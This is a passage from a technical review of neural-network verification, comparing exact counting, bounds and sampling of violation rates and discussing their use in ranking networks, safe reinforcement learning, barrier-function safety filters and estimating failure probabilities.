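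Yes-or-no verifiers can handle much larger networks. The benchmarks of the annual verification competition have included VGG-16, a photograph classifier with 150,528 inputs, about 138 million weights and more than 13 million ReLUs. But a verifier can stop as soon as it finds one counterexample, so a region that contains both safe and unsafe inputs is often easy for it, even though counting the unsafe inputs there is difficult. A typical image question also allows only tiny changes to one photograph, and if every image in that small region is safe, a single set of bounds may be enough to prove it.

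Among methods that estimate a violation rate, only sampling works at a similar scale. Baluta and colleagues used it on image classifiers with up to about 50 million hidden units, and it also works on language models with billions of weights.

### Combining proofs and samples

Sampling is fast and proofs are certain, so a tool can combine them by using samples to choose regions and a verifier to check them. The regression-tree tool by Li and colleagues does this to bound the violation rate, and Marzari and colleagues mention hybrid methods as future work for RF-ProVe.

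Marzari and colleagues ran an exact check on ε-ProVe's 252 safe boxes for a two-input network and found that two contained unsafe inputs, which gives some idea of how many boxes a verifier would reject. Discarding those two would have left a fully certified list with nearly the same coverage. With more inputs, the verifier would probably have to trim or split more of the boxes, because a single unsafe input makes a box fail. It may also be unable to prove that a safe box is safe.

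The reverse combination starts with proven bounds and samples only the undecided boxes. On network 4.3, ProbabilityBounds had settled about 97.3% of the region after 10 seconds. That part needs no sampling, so all the draws can go to the remaining 2.7%, nearly half of which is unsafe. The estimate is then the share of the region proven unsafe plus 2.7% times the unsafe share of the draws. Any error in the unsafe share of the draws is also multiplied by 2.7%, which makes each draw as informative as about 75 draws from the whole region.

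Even so, the combination would rarely save time on a network this small. At the speed in the first table, plain sampling can make about 17 million draws in those 10 seconds, which reduces the typical error to 0.003 percentage points. The combination's main benefit is that the certain bounds hold even if the sample is unrepresentative.

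## What the counts are used for, and when a violation rate is a failure probability

In the paper that named #DNN-Verification, Marzari and colleagues proposed five uses for the count: choosing the safest of several networks, guiding training, estimating the probability of an error, blocking unsafe actions while a system runs, and adding unsafe inputs to the training data. A violation rate is enough for ranking networks, penalizing them during training and checking fairness, but blocking, targeted retraining and repair require knowing which regions are unsafe. The evidence for these uses comes mostly from small robot navigation tasks. Reading a violation rate as the probability of an error is harder to justify, because it assumes that inputs are spread evenly over the region being checked.

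### Ranking networks that all fail

*Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification* (Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli, 2020) proposed safe and violation rates for choosing between trained networks that earn similar rewards. When a task has several rules, the paper averages the rates, so the ranking can depend on which rules the tester includes.

An exact count can rank networks that all fail, such as the three ACAS Xu networks with violation rates of 0.15%, 1.43% and 2.20%. Bounds can too if they don't overlap. After an hour, the ProbabilityBounds intervals for those three networks were far enough apart to rank them with certainty. The CountingProVe intervals for five other ACAS Xu networks all include the range from 2.35% to 3.43%, so they don't rank any of the five.

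Impurity is harmless if it is much smaller than the differences between networks' violation rates. Allowing 0.5% impurity would hardly matter for the robot navigation networks for which Marzari and colleagues computed exact counts, because their rates are all more than a percentage point apart. It would matter for the ACAS Xu network with a rate of 0.15%.

### Steering training

In reinforcement learning, a network (the *policy*) learns to choose actions by trial and error, guided by a reward. Training usually penalises a collision only after it happens. Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, instead penalised a robot's policy for the share of nearby inputs on which it would choose a dangerous action, such as driving forward when an obstacle is close in front.

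Computing that share with a verifier during training would be far too slow. The exact counter ProVe took 2 minutes 37 seconds on average, while 100 random samples took 0.05 seconds and gave almost the same mean rate (76.0% instead of 76.5%). *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a similar sampled penalty. In an unfamiliar test environment, policies trained with the violation penalty reached more goals than those trained with a plain collision penalty (7.7 versus 6.4) and had a 30% lower collision cost.

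More detailed penalties do not always help. In a pendulum task in *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024), adding a density measure to the penalty made the results worse. The paper's explanation is that density values calculated before learning starts are meaningless and can interfere with learning.

Training can also use regions directly. The method in *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain* (Marzari, Liu and colleagues, 2024) draws a small box around the state that preceded each violation and merges similar boxes. It then starts later training episodes inside these boxes with a probability ε that falls over time. The boxes come from logged failures, so it doesn't need a counter to find them.

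The experiments covered four tasks, with 50 runs per method. The method was added to "Lagrangian" versions of two standard algorithms, PPO and TRPO. These versions adjust a penalty to keep violations under a limit, and the table shows the share of training steps that broke that limit with the method added.

| Task | PPO | PPO with ε-retrain | TRPO | TRPO with ε-retrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping robot | 57% | 4% | 51% | 25% |
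| Running robot | 33% | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| Power grid | 44% | 59% | 58% | 79% |
| Navigation | 46% | 44% | 64% | 56% |

Restarting from failures made violations more common on the power grid, where training began more often with the grid already unstable. By the end of training on the two walking robots, all the methods met the limits, and the versions without ε-retrain earned higher rewards.

Marzari and colleagues used a counter only afterwards, to measure violation rates in three of the navigation boxes. The rate was lower with ε-retrain in 10 of 12 comparisons. But these boxes came from the training runs of ε-retrain agents, which may have trained in them, so the comparison probably favours ε-retrain. Clement and colleagues provide better evidence for *enumerated* regions. When they trained safety certificates, boxes of errors helped greatly on a robot arm but much less on pole balancing.

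### Blocking unsafe actions

A *control barrier function* h assigns a number to each state of a system, positive where the state is safe and zero at the edge of the safe set. A controller then allows only actions that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. As h approaches zero, it must fall more and more slowly, so the system cannot cross the edge.

In *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation*, Marzari, Trotti and colleagues (2025) built a safety filter partly from ε-ProVe's unsafe boxes. They recorded states that led to collisions during training, enumerated the boxes of unsafe inputs around each one, and removed those boxes from the safe set. While the robot drives, an optimiser makes the smallest change to the policy's chosen speeds that satisfies the control barrier function's inequality.

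With the filter, no policy collided in 100 simulated runs. On a real wheeled robot, the collision rate fell from 24.9% to 0% and the success rate rose from 72.7% to 100%, averaged over ten runs. If there were only ten runs in all, zero collisions would be compatible with a true collision rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence.

It is also unclear how much the enumeration contributed. The barrier function depends on the distance to obstacles that the robot's sensors detect as it drives, and the experiments did not include a filter without the enumerated boxes. The formula uses only the centre of each box, so the box's shape has no effect. As printed, the formula also makes the required clearance increase with the robot's distance from a box, which is presumably a mistake.

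Marzari and colleagues note that it is acceptable for a filter to treat a safe area as unsafe, but not to treat an unsafe area as safe. ε-ProVe's purity guarantee addresses only the acceptable error, since it limits how many safe inputs the unsafe boxes contain. A filter needs a limit on how many unsafe inputs the boxes miss.

In the example network, ε-ProVe's unsafe boxes cover 18.8% of the square. A filter that blocks only those boxes would let through the remaining unsafe inputs, which cover 2.3% of the square and make up one ninth of all unsafe inputs. A filter that allows only the safe boxes would block every unsafe input, but it would also block 2.3% of the square that is safe. The safer design therefore keeps the system inside a certified under-approximation of the safe set, such as PREMAP's polytopes, or outside an over-approximation of the unsafe set, such as INVPROP's. Even a small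 fraction of unsafe inputs in the safe boxes can be serious if the system encounters those inputs often.

### Repair, fairness and explanations

In their enumeration paper, Marzari and colleagues suggest retraining the network on unsafe areas to patch them. Impure boxes are tolerable here if the program checks each example before using it, as Clement and colleagues do. But retraining changes the weights, so the old list no longer describes the unsafe set and the tester must count again. A repair can also do harm elsewhere. In the example network, raising the constant from 0.25 to 1 removes every violation but also raises y by 0.75 on inputs that were already safe.

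Checking fairness between groups requires rates but no list of regions. Boetius and colleagues contrast demographic parity with a yes-or-no rule under which two people who differ only in a protected attribute, such as gender, must receive the same decision. A network that never receives the attribute can satisfy that rule trivially, even if its other inputs reveal the same information, but it can still violate demographic parity. The rates must reflect the real population, since unrealistic inputs changed some verdicts in the fairness benchmark described earlier.

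Sampling guarantees can also apply to *counterfactual explanations*, which describe what a person could change to get a different decision, such as "earn £2,000 more and the bank will approve the loan". The advice fails if the bank retrains its network in the meantime and the new one still rejects the loan. To test for this, we can sample random changes to the weights instead of random inputs. If 1,379 altered networks all approve the loan, then by the zero-failure bound we can be 99.9% confident that at least 99.5% of such networks would. This method requires no regions and allows a small share of the altered networks to reject the loan, but real retraining may change the weights in ways the random changes do not represent.

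### From a share of the region to a probability

Marzari and colleagues write that the violation rate can be interpreted as the probability of violating the property, and illustrate this with uniformly drawn inputs. Three years earlier, Corsi and colleagues had warned that the rates "do not measure the true probability" of a violation in use, because some states occur more often than others. They add that a rate is usually an upper or lower bound on that probability, but in general it is neither.

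In the first section, changing the distribution of x₂ moved the example network's failure probability from 21.1% to 7% or 35%. More extreme changes can move it much further, because unsafe inputs fill 62.5% of the top quarter of the square, where x₂ is above 0.75, and none of the lower half. Suppose that all inputs come from these two strips and are evenly spread within each:

- If 96% come from the top quarter, the failure probability is 0.96 × 62.5% = 60%.
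- If 1.6% come from the top quarter, it is 0.016 × 62.5% = 1%.

The network, the rule and the violation rate are the same in both cases.

If the input density is never more than M times the uniform density over the region, the failure probability is at most M times the violation rate. With M = 10, a rate of 0.15% gives a limit of 1.5%. In the first case above, M is 3.84, so the limit is 81%, compared with the true 60%. The same factor applies to impurity. If a box is 0.5% impure by volume and M is 10 for inputs within it, those inputs could fail up to 5% of the time.

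A list of certified regions is more useful than a rate when the distribution is uncertain or may change. Splitting the example's square into 64 small squares gave 12 that are unsafe and 3 that are undecided. Of the 16 in the top quarter, 9 are unsafe and 2 are undecided, so the failure probability in the first case must be between 54% and 66%. Calculating this range doesn't require running the network again.

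All these probabilities are also conditional on the input being in the property's region. The overall chance of breaking φ2, for example, depends on how often a distant, slow intruder appears.

### Inputs that cannot occur

Inputs often depend on each other, but a box lets each one vary independently. In the navigation experiments by Marchesini and colleagues, the box for the forward-driving rule limits the front laser to readings of at most 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, and lets the other ten lasers take any value. But a wall directly ahead would normally be close to the neighbouring lasers too. If a wall always made two of them read below 0.2, only 4% of the box could describe a wall, and the violation rate would depend mostly on other scenes, many of them impossible.

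Excluding such inputs can change the answer greatly, as it did in Marzari and Marchesini's test of a recurrent network.

### When the network chooses its next inputs

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) emphasises that a controller's policy shapes its own input distribution, because the controller's actions affect what it encounters next. Small errors can also build up, so a policy that passes a local check at every step may still fail over a long run.

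To see how strong the effect can be, fix x₁ at 0.8 in the example network and let its output change x₂. With x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.8, the output is y = 1.25 − 2x₂, and inputs are unsafe when x₂ is above 0.625. If x₂ starts anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability, the first input is unsafe 37.5% of the time. Now compare two systems that the network might control:

- In the first, x₂ changes by 0.1(y − 0.25) at each step. Every run settles at x₂ = 0.5, where y = 0.25, and violations stop.
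- In the second, x₂ changes by 0.1(y + 0.25). Every run settles at x₂ = 0.75, where y = −0.25, and every step is a violation.

The long-run failure rate is 0% in one system and 100% in the other, and no count over the network's inputs alone could distinguish them.

Even a correct failure probability per step isn't enough to calculate the probability that a run contains a failure. If each step fails with probability 0.15%, independently of the others, about 53% of 500-step runs contain a failure. If failures instead come in bursts of 50 steps, at the same average rate, only about 1.5% of runs do.

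Multi-step verification addresses this by modelling the environment as well as the policy and following the possible states over time. According to the survey by Marzari and colleagues, such methods are much harder to scale and have no standard benchmarks. The model of the environment may also be wrong.

### When an adversary chooses the inputs

If an attacker can choose any input in the region, any violation rate above zero means that an attack exists.

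For an attacker who can alter an input only slightly, the important quantity is the share of the region that lies near a violation. In the original example network, an attacker who can move each input by up to 0.1 without leaving the square can reach a violation from 33% of the square, compared with the 21% that is already unsafe. Calculating this share requires knowing where the unsafe set is, and an impure safe box could hide the inputs that the attacker wants.

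### Do violation rates track failures?

Marchesini and colleagues trained navigation policies with fixed or moving obstacles, measured their formal violation rates for three rules, and recorded how often the best policies hit obstacles in the separate test environment. These results allow a rough comparison between violation rates and collision rates. The table shows the sum of the three violation rates.

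| Training method | Rates, fixed obstacles | Rates, moving obstacles | Collision cost in test | Goals reached in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1.24 | 1.00 | 52.0 | 10.0 |
| Collision penalty | 1.21 | 0.44 | 25.5 | 6.4 |
| Lagrangian limit | 1.17 | 0.37 | 18.2 | 2.5 |
| Violation penalty | 1.11 | 0.31 | 17.9 | 7.7 |

(The paper prints 1.21 for the Lagrangian method with fixed obstacles, but its three rates add up to 1.17.)

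Both sets of rates put the four methods in the same order as the collision costs, which supports using rates for ranking. The sizes of the differences match less well. With fixed obstacles, training without a penalty gives a total only 2% higher than training with a collision penalty, but twice the collision cost in the test. The individual rates also often vary more between training runs than between methods, so a comparison of four methods is weak evidence either way.

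The ε-retrain experiments are similarly mixed. In the navigation task, ordinary TRPO ended with the same average collision cost with and without ε-retrain, and the violation rates in the three boxes were close. PPO had fewer collisions and lower violation rates with ε-retrain than without it. Lagrangian PPO had comparable collision costs with and without ε-retrain, although its violation rate in one box was 0.012% with ε-retrain and 0.1% without it.

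Corsi and colleagues compared formal safe rates on the ACAS networks with rates from simulated runs, and they consider simulation an imprecise way to estimate the safe rate. However, the simulated rate weights each state by how often it occurs in the simulated encounters, while the formal rate weights all states equally, so the two could differ even if both were exact.
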